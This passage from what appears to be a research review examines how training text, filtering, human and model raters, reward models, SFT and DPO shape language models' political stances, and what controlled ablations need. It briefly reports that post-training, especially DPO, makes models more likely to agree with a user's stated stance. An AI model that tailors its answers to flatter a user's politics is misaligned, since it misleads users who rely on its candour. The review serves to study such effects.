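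Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another reason averaging might fail. Raters who work under the same stressful conditions could all start to prefer, for example, more comforting answers. Hiring more raters under those conditions wouldn't remove the bias. They haven't yet tested this hypothesis.

### When the rater is a model

Language models now produce many of the labels, and their own training affects how they label. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) points out that if a model with a fixed political lean replaces human annotators, it can systematically under-represent some of their views. In the YouTube study, GPT-4o-mini matched Democrats' labels 59.6% of the time, independents' 58.6% and Republicans' 55.2%. Llama and Mistral models also agreed most with Democrats and least with Republicans.

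A small lean in an AI rater can have a large effect. If the rater gives a 55% probability to the answer supporting a carbon tax whenever two answers are equally good, and the developer records only its more probable choice, the supporting answer wins every such pair. The same would happen in a majority vote of a very large panel split 55–45.

When a model rates the data, its labels also reflect earlier decisions by the company that made it. If OpenAI's human raters liked a certain way of discussing taxes, that preference could reach Olmo 3 through the GPT model that graded some of its preference data, even though those raters never saw an Olmo answer. Replacing human raters with a model therefore makes the human influence harder to trace but doesn't remove it.

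When a reward model rates the answers, its pretraining also affects the scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting some from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. In an earlier pair of reward models that also shared training data, the two versions scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version variants of "Love".

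The original Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way. Bringing the two kinds of reward model close together took about 100,000 preference pairs, and versions built on Qwen remained different even after that many. Pretraining text therefore influences a reward model, as do people's labels.

These differences don't clearly correspond to left and right. In a comparison of ten existing reward models, those built on Llama favoured words about fairness, which liberals stress, but also about authority, which conservatives stress. Those built on Gemma favoured words about care, but also about loyalty and purity.

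Reward models can also resemble each other in whose opinions they favour. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the possible answers to American survey questions. Elle then ranked political parties for each model by how closely its scores matched their supporters' opinions, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.83. But there were few parties to rank, and three of the seven models came from the same project. Overall, the models best matched the opinions of Southerners with less formal education, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that liberal raters produce liberal reward models.

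### Raters, instructions and prompts

When a study compares two sets of labels, the effects of the raters, their instructions and the prompts they saw can be hard to separate. The four-country test used PRISM, in which people rated answers in their own conversations, so the Chilean and British raters differed in what they talked about as well as where they lived. If the test had found a difference between countries, either could have caused it.

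Companies that train models on their users' choices face the same problem. ChatGPT sometimes asks a user to choose between two answers, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presumes that these choices will help train later reward models. Conservative and liberal users probably ask about different things and may use different chatbots. In an experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

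Three studies have varied who labels the data. Pofcher and colleagues had different groups of people label the same comments, but trained classifiers instead of chatbots. Ali and colleagues trained chatbots on real people's ratings, but the groups didn't necessarily rate the same answers from the shared pool, and the study measured toxicity and emotional awareness rather than political positions. Törnberg and colleagues measured political positions, but used simulated raters. None of the three studies combined real raters, identical answers and a test of the chatbot's politics.

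The same simulation also varied the prompts separately, by leaving out whole topics while keeping the mix of raters the same.

The effect of instructions is the least clear. In a pilot for the YouTube study, raters had to label each comment positive or not positive, and they agreed less than when they had four options. The result shows that the design of the task can change the labels, but not whether it would change a model's politics. Ali and colleagues' comparison of rating scales doesn't answer that question either, because they converted the same five-point ratings into shorter scales afterwards.

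The effect of a rater's instructions is easier to see when the rater is an AI. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes an AI judge that scores each answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right) by comparing it with a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference point for the topic. A score of 3 earns the highest reward. If the left-leaning reference point for climate policy were a ban on petrol cars and the right-leaning one a small carbon tax, an answer in favour of a large carbon tax might count as balanced. If the right-leaning reference point were instead the abolition of all climate rules, the same answer would count as left-leaning. A developer could have the judge score the same answers using each pair of reference points, then train one model on each set of scores. Any consistent political difference between the two models would then come from the judge's instructions.

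## How example answers and preference labels move a model's stance

The effect of preference labels, whoever supplies them, depends partly on what the model would have answered without them, because developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. A short formula shows how the labels and the starting point combine.

### Rewards and starting odds

Training against a reward model aims to maximise the average value of

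$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward for an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. At the best possible solution, moving a little probability from answer $b$ to answer $a$ can't improve the total, so the expression must have the same value for both answers. Rearranging gives the new odds:

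$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a|x)}{\pi_\theta(b|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)}\times\exp\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training with a reward model multiplies the starting model's odds of giving one answer over another by exp(d/β), where d is the difference between the two answers' rewards and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same solution without a separate reward model.

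Suppose a model starts out supporting the carbon tax in 70% of its answers and opposing it in 30%. If both answers get the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 70 to 30, so raters who don't care about the tax leave the model's lean unchanged. To reach even odds, the opposing answer needs an advantage in scaled reward (the reward difference divided by $\beta$) of $\log(70/30)\approx 0.85$. The same advantage for the supporting answer would raise its share to about 84%. A model that starts at 99 to 1 needs an advantage of 4.6 to reach even odds. If the starting model never gives an answer, no reward can make the trained model give it.

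A common value of $\beta$ is 0.1. At that value, an unscaled reward difference of 0.085 is enough to move a model from a 70-to-30 preference between two answers to an even split. A reward model learns a difference that small when raters prefer the opposing answer only 52% of the time. Slightly lopsided labels could therefore cancel a strong lean in theory, but developers stop training long before the model reaches this theoretical solution, so only experiments can show how far labels move a model.

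Preference labels can also shift a model's stance when the raters ignore politics. Suppose 70% of a model's answers support a policy and the rest oppose it, and that 60% of the supporting answers are clearly written, compared with 40% of the opposing ones. If raters reward only clear writing, and training on their labels quadruples the odds of each clear answer relative to each unclear one, support rises to about 75%.

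Reward models respond strongly to style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or vagueness, and asked people and models to choose between versions. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models did so more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, which they favoured more than people did. A reward model that scores vague answers highly could make an assistant less committal about a carbon tax even if no rater wanted that.

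Unlike preference training, SFT has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the examples. If 67% of the example answers to a question support the tax, the ideal result is 67% support, whether the model started at 20% or 90%. So on questions that resemble the examples, SFT replaces the starting odds, while preference training multiplies them. This is a reason to expect SFT to affect a model's stance more, unless the labels consistently favour one side.

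### Two sets of example answers

Bhatia and colleagues tested this by tracking four base models through post-training, two from Meta's Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family (4 and 8 billion). They drew 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular intervals during training, they sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

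Two copies of each base model went through SFT. One was trained on WildChat, the collection of real users' chats that was also used to train Olmo 3, and the other on Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Neither dataset was made to teach political views.

On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. This probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

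The two datasets differ in much the same way. Among the examples related to the researchers' questions, 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. The researchers examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples more closely. Of these, 62% were refusals, and the rest discussed the issue in a balanced way. Much of the neutrality that the models learned was therefore avoidance of the question, which they picked up from GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the original replies.

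Some of the early movement may come from the measurement problem described earlier, since a base model that is just learning to answer questions will seem to acquire opinions quickly. But that can't explain why copies of the same base model, with the same web text $W$ but different curation ($C$ and $C'$), ended up with different stances. Both copies had learned to answer questions, so comparing them gives better evidence for the developers' role than comparing a base model with its chat version.

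But the result doesn't show that Alpaca makes models left-wing. Supporting the topic is the left-wing answer on about seven of the 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and action on climate change, and is closer to the right-wing answer on the death penalty and religion. A dataset of agreeable answers would therefore look left-leaning on most of this test even if it had no consistent ideology. Bhatia and colleagues connect Alpaca's skew to the agreeableness of synthetic data.

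### The value gap

The researchers trained their SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each, and compared three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard way to train against a separate reward model. DPO learns from the pairs directly, as before. SimPO does too, but it leaves the starting model out of the calculation and pushes the preferred answer's average log-probability per token above the rejected answer's by a fixed margin.

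Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference data change a model's stance little or not at all. This fits most of their results, but not all. The table shows how training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of a supportive answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

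The 27-point shift on climate change is more than minimal, and SimPO moved the model on immigration slightly more than SFT on Alpaca moved the Llama model. All of these shifts are smaller than the 38-point shift from WildChat.

The researchers' explanation is that ordinary preference data have a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers take similar positions. They measured the gap as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. If one answer has probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for support, neutral and oppose, and the other has 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the distance is

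$$\sqrt{(0.8-0.7)^2+(0.2-0.3)^2+0^2}\approx 0.14$$

Two answers that take clearly opposite sides are 1.41 apart. In both datasets, the gap between most pairs was very small, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. Under the formula above, labels like these create almost no reward difference between supporting and opposing answers, so the starting odds barely change.

This explanation is convincing, but the distance measures only the size of a gap, not its direction. A dataset with large gaps could have no overall effect on a model's stance if the preferred answer supported the carbon tax in half the pairs and opposed it in the other half. Small gaps in the same direction could add up over 61,000 pairs, which may be why every entry in the table is positive.

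The direction of the gap between preferred and rejected answers also matters for Olmo 3, whose preference data contain many more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. If both answers in a pair lean left to the same degree, preferring one of them doesn't push the model left. To find out which way the labels push the model, researchers would have to subtract the average stance score of the rejected answers from that of the preferred ones.

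### The same answers with the labels reversed

To see what the algorithms do when the gap is large, Bhatia and colleagues had another Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two datasets from these pairs, one with the supporting answers labeled as preferred and the other with the opposing answers labeled as preferred. The prompts and answers are identical, so any difference between the resulting models must come from the labels or from random variation in training.

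The next table averages the published results over all 11 topics. Each number is the change in the probability of the stance the labels favoured.

| SFT data, and the answer the labels favoured | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, supporting | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| WildChat, opposing | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Alpaca, supporting | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca, opposing | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

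The WildChat rows are for the smaller Llama model. The published Alpaca shifts are identical for Llama and Qwen in every cell, probably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear which model the Alpaca rows describe.

DPO could overturn what SFT had taught. On abortion, one set of labels raised the WildChat model's probability of support by 84 points, and the other raised its probability of opposition by 90 points. Preference labels can therefore determine a stance almost completely. The ordinary datasets had less effect because of what their labels rewarded, not because preference training always comes too late to matter.

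Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already favours, but moves the model only partway towards one it doesn't. Qwen's results after training on WildChat fit this, with average shifts of 44 points towards support and 23 towards opposition. Llama's results don't, because DPO moved it slightly further towards opposition than towards support.

PPO seems to preserve the model's stance after SFT on WildChat but not after SFT on Alpaca, where it moved the model 36 points towards opposition. This may be because PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. After WildChat, the model mostly writes neutral answers or refusals, so it rarely produces an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly. DPO learns from the supplied answers whether or not the model would have written them. If this explanation is right, the SFT data affect both the model's initial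 stance and how far later preference labels can move it.

A difference in learning rates also weakens the comparison between algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues used the settings that earlier work recommended for each method, and the learning rate for DPO was 20 times as high as for PPO or SimPO. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model, so DPO may have moved the models further partly because it took larger steps. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to the drift penalty and SimPO's to its fixed margin. They varied both settings but don't report varying the learning rate.

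They also report that a larger penalty coefficient $\beta$ in DPO allowed larger shifts, but the formula implies that a larger $\beta$ keeps a fully trained model closer to its starting point. Either the runs ended too early for the formula to apply, or the description is reversed. The results with flipped labels are good evidence that labels can move a stance, but the evidence for the ranking of the three methods is much weaker.

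### Tuning a model on purpose

A developer can get a particular political result from a model without much data. Rozado used millions of words of partisan text to shift GPT-3.5 to the left and to the right. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) later did something similar with two smaller open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on a single graphics card.

The right-leaning posts came from Truth Social and the left-leaning ones from political forums on Reddit. A larger Llama model removed low-quality posts and those that didn't fit the intended ideology. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction that the post could answer. This produced about 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for SFT. For DPO, the larger model also wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each instruction, which gave 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning pairs.

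These pairs have a very large value gap. In one right-leaning pair, the instruction is about how the model makes sure its sources are credible. The preferred answer names the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one names the New York Times and the BBC.

Both kinds of training moved the models in the intended direction, as measured by the Political Compass test and by GPT-4's ratings of their answers. Training on the raw posts without instructions worked less well. Agiza and colleagues found that the DPO models gave more coherent answers than models trained on social media posts, probably because a language model had written the DPO examples.

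GPT-4 rated answers to only five prompts. Two were identical, and the other three asked directly about the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Shifts in these answers don't show how the models would answer a practical question about taxes. But the experiment shows that a few thousand pairs are enough to make a model openly partisan. The small value gaps in ordinary preference datasets suggest that those datasets work differently.

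*Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes a later attempt to turn a model into a convincing party politician. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 27B on party manifestos, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to favour partisan answers over neutral or opposing ones. They argue that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone adds a partisan style over an ingrained tendency toward encyclopedic neutrality, and that the model becomes neutral again when someone challenges it.

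This seems to conflict with the finding that SFT matters most, but the two projects used different data. Bhatia and colleagues found little effect from preference pairs whose answers took similar positions, whereas *Digital Pantheon* used pairs chosen for their political contrast. Preference data can also show a model what to avoid, which SFT does not do, and this matters if the aim is to remove a strong tendency toward neutrality.

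### Later tests of the training stages

Google DeepMind has since found a similar pattern in much larger models, though not on political questions. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only pretraining and SFT on the company's usual data. The SFT-only models behaved very much like the finished ones on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat on programming tasks, and 50,000 real user prompts.

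This result makes it more plausible that SFT also sets much of a commercial chatbot's political stance. But the researchers caution against applying it to other companies' models, and the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because the two versions of each model had the same pretraining and the same SFT. Google could easily run a political version of the test, which would show whether reinforcement learning adds anything to Gemini's stance.

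The source of a trait that appears after SFT may be hard to find in the examples. A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait, such as negative emotion or confusion about the date, from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. If political lean behaves the same way, a developer could delete every example that supports a carbon tax and still end up with a model that supports one. This could happen, for instance, if the model learns to write like a policy briefing, as in the earlier example.

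Preference training can have a larger effect on how a model responds to a user's opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much a user's stated stance affected several open models at successive stages of training. Post-training made all of them more likely to agree with the user. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the largest increase came at the DPO stage, from 19 points to 42.

That increase matters for political audits because chatbots adapt their answers to the apparent politics of the person asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel showed. DPO could leave a model's default answer on the carbon tax unchanged and still make it much more likely to agree with a user who supports or opposes the tax. Which training stage affects the answer most may therefore depend on whether the prompt reveals the user's views.

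### Values that reward models inherit

The reward in the formula reflects both the labels and the preferences that the reward model inherits from the language model it was built on. This is why reward models built on Llama favour words about achievement, while those built on Gemma favour words about relationships.

To track this difference during training, Christian and colleagues saved their reward models every 1,000 steps and ranked all one-word answers by score. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training. In separate runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the final gap, and the two families ended up close together with the most data.

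Qwen, the family that still differed from the others even with the most data, favoured relationship words more than Gemma did, and that preference didn't weaken during training on the 77,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team, built on Llama and Gemma, also differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values too.

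The original base models already differed in the same way, so Meta's and Google's post-training can't be the only source of the gap. Christian and colleagues also ran the reward formula backwards. If training on a reward turned one model into another, then the reward must be proportional to the log of the ratio between their probabilities, plus a constant:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)}+c(x)$$

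The researchers calculated the imaginary reward that would turn an instruction-trained Gemma model into a Llama model, giving more weight to words that at least one of the two was likely to use. On the question of what the greatest thing ever is, this reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of models. The difference generally grew with model size, so larger models don't seem to converge on the same values.

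Pretraining can therefore affect the final odds twice, through the starting model and through the reward. Suppose the starting model supports the carbon tax 70% of the time and raters are evenly divided. If the reward model has inherited a scaled advantage of 0.3 for supporting answers, and training on the raters' labels doesn't remove it, support rises to 76%. An audit of the raters would find nothing wrong, because the extra six points came from the reward model.

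This partly supports the view that models mirror the web, because it shows that preference labels don't erase what a model learned in pretraining. But Llama and Gemma learned different values from pretraining, and Meta and Google each chose the text for it. The difference could come from the companies' choice of sources or from their filters.

### Truthfulness training and political lean

Reward models trained to recognise true statements provide a more direct link to politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) built such reward models from three sizes of Pythia, the open base model trained on the Pile. They used four datasets in which a true answer or statement is preferred to a false one. Three cover school science, facts from Wikipedia and common misconceptions, respectively. The fourth contains simple facts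 and falsehoods that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Gemini.

The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements received higher scores on average. The lean was usually stronger in larger models. Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also favoured left-leaning statements.

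Fulay and colleagues found that political content made up about 2% of the truthfulness dataset on misconceptions and less than 1% of the others. They removed what they found before training the reward models, so it can't explain the 11 results.

They also tested whether style was responsible for the lean. If words like "not" are common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could score right-leaning statements lower because of their wording. If so, a simple model that looks only at three-word sequences should show the same political lean. The simple model did show it on the generated facts, where style is a likely explanation, but its results on the other three datasets had no clear connection to the larger models' lean.

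Fulay and colleagues don't determine what causes the left lean. Pretraining is a plausible source, because the Pile contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents and Christian and colleagues showed that reward models can keep a base model's values. If so, training for truthfulness may bring out an association Pythia had already learned between left-leaning positions and reliable text. Training new reward models with the true and false labels swapped would help test this. If they favoured right-leaning statements, the lean would depend on what the model associates with truth. If they still favoured left-leaning statements, the lean would more likely be a preference that the labels hadn't changed.

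The political statements themselves may also have skewed the results. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive, even though it was told to match the two sides in style and length. Some pairs may involve facts as well as values. On climate change, a reward model that has learned to recognise scientific claims could favour the left-leaning statement because it is more accurate.

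This lean seems to conflict with Elle's finding that reward models matched less educated Southerners, since two of the same models scored left-leaning statements higher in the test by Fulay and colleagues. The methods probably account for much of the difference. Elle converted the rewards for the possible survey answers into probabilities and compared them with each group's answers. Similar rewards produce nearly even probabilities, which resemble the answers of a group whose members disagree with each other. Groups with more extreme ideologies matched poorly in Elle's results, as this explanation predicts. A reward model can therefore score left-leaning statements slightly higher and still look closest to a group that isn't especially left-wing.

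Preference training can act on even the small margin between two answers' scores, because it depends on which answer scores higher and by how much. Fulay and colleagues' paired comparison is the more relevant of the two for predicting how a reward model would shift an assistant's stance, but they didn't test this by training an assistant with their reward models.

The direction of the lean also depended on the issue, which fits the view that the question needs to be split. Both the ordinary reward models and the truthfulness models favoured the right on taxes. The truthfulness models also favoured the right on the death penalty, by about 0.15 points of reward, and the left on labour unions, by about 0.23. If a developer with no political aim used them to make an assistant more truthful, the same labels might move it right on the death penalty and left on labour unions.

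## What a controlled ablation must show

Suppose a developer replaces its quality filter, and its next model's score on support for a carbon tax rises from +0.1 to +0.4. A critic who blames the filter is claiming that the change of filter, rather than the text being filtered, caused the shift.

Researchers can test the claim with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one ingredient of training and holds the rest fixed. Write $W$ for the text, $C$ for the old filter and $C'$ for the new one. The critic needs the difference

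$$s(W,C')-s(W,C)$$

to be about 0.3 when only the filter has changed. The words "and not the text" require a similar difference on some other text $W'$ as well. If the new filter raises support for the tax only on text that already favours it, the text is also a cause.

A convincing ablation has to meet nine requirements, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

### A named baseline and a matched swap

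The researchers first have to name the baseline. They could compare the new filter with the old one, with no filter, or with a rule that deletes the same number of pages at random, and each comparison might give a different result. Having no filter is a poor baseline because the unfiltered model trains on more text, or on the same pages fewer times, and either difference could change its answers. Random deletion avoids this problem. The researchers should also specify the crawl, because using a different one can reverse the result.

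A controlled ablation must also use a matched swap, which replaces one dataset with another that has the same topic, style and number of tokens but a different slant. Otherwise, researchers can mistake an effect of topic or style for an effect of slant. If a team replaces editorials supporting a carbon tax with forum posts opposing it, the model's answer may change because of the posts' arguments or because the model now writes in the style of forum posts.

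Bhatia and colleagues reversed preference labels, which matches the two training sets almost perfectly because both models learn from the same prompts and answers. Elbouanani and colleagues swapped Wikipedia for Grokipedia and matched the topics and the amount of training. But people wrote Wikipedia and a language model wrote most of Grokipedia, so some of the difference between the trained models could come from whether a person or a model wrote the text.

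Researchers need two comparisons to measure a filter's effect. Comparing the filter with random deletion gives its whole effect, including any effect of letting in more news. Comparing it with a random sample that has the same mix of topics gives only the part that doesn't come from the choice of topics.

### Crossing curation with text

An ablation on one corpus can't show whether the same curation choice would have the same effect on another. A crossed design tests this by training a model on every combination of corpus and curation choice. Two corpora and two filters, for example, require four models.

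Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, provide an example from outside politics. They compared 25 one-billion-parameter models trained with identical settings on different data, using CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. These tests measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a version that contradicts the stereotype. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points on a corpus that combines RefinedWeb with other Common Crawl text, but lowered it by 1.85 points on another corpus, DCLM-Baseline. A team that tested only one corpus could have mistaken its result for a general effect of the filter.

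Researchers can also cross base models with post-training data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They used two models, OLMo and T5, whose original fine-tuning had pushed some of these biases in opposite directions. They trained each model three times on its own instruction data and three times on the other's.

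They also said in advance what each explanation predicted. If the instruction data caused the biases, models with the same instruction data should have similar scores, and if pretraining caused them, models with the same base should. The scores grouped better by base model than by instruction data. The team used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and so might limit what the instruction data could change. But versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

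This doesn't separate the web's influence from the developer's, however. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining data, and each developer had chosen and filtered that data. The same limitation applies to the reward models of Christian and colleagues. They trained each of two base models on each of two preference datasets and found that the choice of dataset made little difference. To separate the effect of curation from that of the text, researchers have to apply the same filters to different crawls and pretrain a model on each result. Itzhak and colleagues called pretraining one model on several corpora "costly and unrealistic", but the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues tested show that it can be done at a small scale.

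### Why no single percentage is right

Suppose researchers run a crossed experiment with balanced or skewed text and balanced or skewed raters, and get these stance scores:

| | Balanced raters | Skewed raters |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced text | 0 | 0.10 |
| Skewed text | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The share of the 0.50 that we attribute to the raters depends on the starting point. If a developer has both problems and replaces the raters, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.10, so the raters seem responsible for 80% of the lean. If a developer has neither problem and then hires skewed raters, the score rises from 0 to 0.10, which is only 20% of the same lean. The numbers for the text are identical, so the shares for the two causes add up to 160% by the first method and 40% by the second.

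The shares don't add up to 100% because part of the lean appears only when both causes are present. This part is called the interaction:

$$0.50-0.10-0.10+0=0.30$$

It could arise, for example, if a model trained on balanced text writes few strongly slanted answers for skewed raters to reward.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, produces shares that do add up. It adds the causes in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. With $W$ and $C$ for the balanced text and raters, and $W'$ and $C'$ for the skewed ones, the raters' share is

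$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\big[s(W,C')-s(W,C)\big]+\big[s(W',C')-s(W',C)\big]\Big)=\frac{0.10+0.40}{2}=0.25$$

The text also gets 0.25, so each cause gets half of the lean.

Half is a reasonable answer for dividing the cost of a repair between two parties, but it doesn't predict what will happen if a developer replaces the raters, because no two adjacent cells in the table differ by 0.25. The right figure is 80% for a developer deciding what to fix and 20% for one deciding whether to take a new risk.

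The Shapley value also depends on how we count the causes. Suppose a lean appears only when the text, the raters and the raters' instructions are all skewed. If we count these as three causes, each gets a third, so the developer's two choices, the raters and their instructions, get two-thirds. If we combine those two choices into one cause, "curation", it gets half, even though the model is the same. A percentage attributed to "the developer" therefore means little unless we know how the researchers divided up the developer's choices. They should publish all four scores so that readers can calculate whichever share they need.

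Whether two causes appear to interact also depends on the scale. Suppose a model supports the tax in 80% of its answers, and two causes each multiply the odds of support by four. Adding one cause raises support to 94%, and then adding the other raises it to 98%. In percentage points, each cause appears to weaken the other's effect, but in odds they don't interact. The interaction in the table is not an artefact of scale, because if the two causes had simply multiplied the odds, the score with both would have been about 0.20.

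### Several training runs

Two models trained on the same data in the same way can still differ, because a number called the random seed determines each model's initial values and the order of its training data. Researchers who train only one model per condition can mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the curation.

Earlier work on gender bias showed that the random seed alone can have a large effect. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of an older language model, BERT, that differed only in their seeds. The copies averaged 0.45 on one measure of gender bias, but two of them differed by 0.203. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found that bias scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60 between runs.

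Yahia and colleagues tested ten copies of Pythia with different seeds. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points and a range of 3.94 points. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the range was 19.44 points. A model's score on one political issue may likewise vary much more between seeds than its average over many issues, partly because the single-issue score depends on fewer questions.

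These figures help in judging the filter result above, because Yahia and colleagues had only one run for each data recipe. If the filtered models vary as much as the Pythia copies, two runs on identical data will differ by more than about 3.4 points one time in twenty. The increase of 3.70 points is just above that threshold, and the decrease of 1.85 points is well below it. The two changes differ by 5.55 points. That difference depends on four runs, and chance would make it larger than about 4.7 points one time in twenty. It only narrowly exceeds that threshold, and it is one of many possible comparisons among 25 recipes. On StereoSet, the filter raised the scores on both corpora, by 2.00 and 1.00 points. The evidence that this filter has opposite effects on different text is therefore weak.

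An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and researchers train $k$ models for each combination, the standard errors are

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}\quad\text{for a difference between two cells,}\qquad \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}\quad\text{for the interaction.}$$

Measuring the interaction as precisely takes twice as many runs. With three runs per cell and a $\sigma$ of 0.05, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.06. That is small enough to detect the interaction of 0.30 in the example, but not one of 0.10.

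Using the same seed in every condition makes an experiment repeatable, but it can't show what would have happened with another seed. Elbouanani and colleagues report one seed, 42, for all their runs. Their confidence intervals describe how much the result varies between political questions, but not how much it varies between training runs.

If the runs disagree, the test may be unreliable or the models may have learned different biases, as *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out. Researchers can start to distinguish these explanations by giving each model several versions of the same test. If each model's score is stable across versions but the scores differ between models, the models probably learned different biases.

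### A neutral fine-tuning control

When researchers fine-tune an existing model on slanted text, they also need a copy fine-tuned on neutral text. Otherwise they may conclude that the slant caused a change that any further training would have produced.

Kamal and colleagues' detailed results show how misleading it can be to compare a trained model with the original. They paired each of four political datasets with a non-political one for the same kind of task. For question answering, the non-political data were mathematics problems. Training on these moved Llama's economic score on the Political Compass by 3.20 points, while training on political questions and answers moved it by only 0.40 in the same direction. The political data seem to have had almost no effect compared with the original model, but compared with the copy trained on mathematics, they moved the score by 2.80 points in the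 opposite direction.

The direct comparisons also count against the researchers' conclusion that political content makes no difference. In one comparison, the neutral dataset was made up of film reviews and the political one of news articles. In three of the four models, the copies trained on these two datasets differed by 1.6 to 2.4 points on the social scale.

Comparing a model trained on slanted news articles with one trained on film reviews doesn't show that the slant caused the difference in their political positions, because news articles and film reviews differ in many other ways. A better neutral control would come from the same source as the slanted text. For the encyclopedia experiment, this could be a copy of the model trained on nonpolitical Wikipedia articles, such as those about beetles and bridges. It would show how much of the change after training on Wikipedia came from the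 political articles and how much came from training on encyclopedia articles in general.

Another control keeps the political text but breaks its connection to the labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,240 new pairs of political prompts, whose answers follow four editorial profiles from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One model trains on the answers with the correct profile attached to each, and another trains on the same answers with the profiles shuffled. Both models see the same political text, so if only the first learns to give more even-handed answers on request, the reason must be the match between profile and answer. Researchers could apply the same control to preference data by choosing the preferred answer in each pair at random and comparing the result with training on the real labels.

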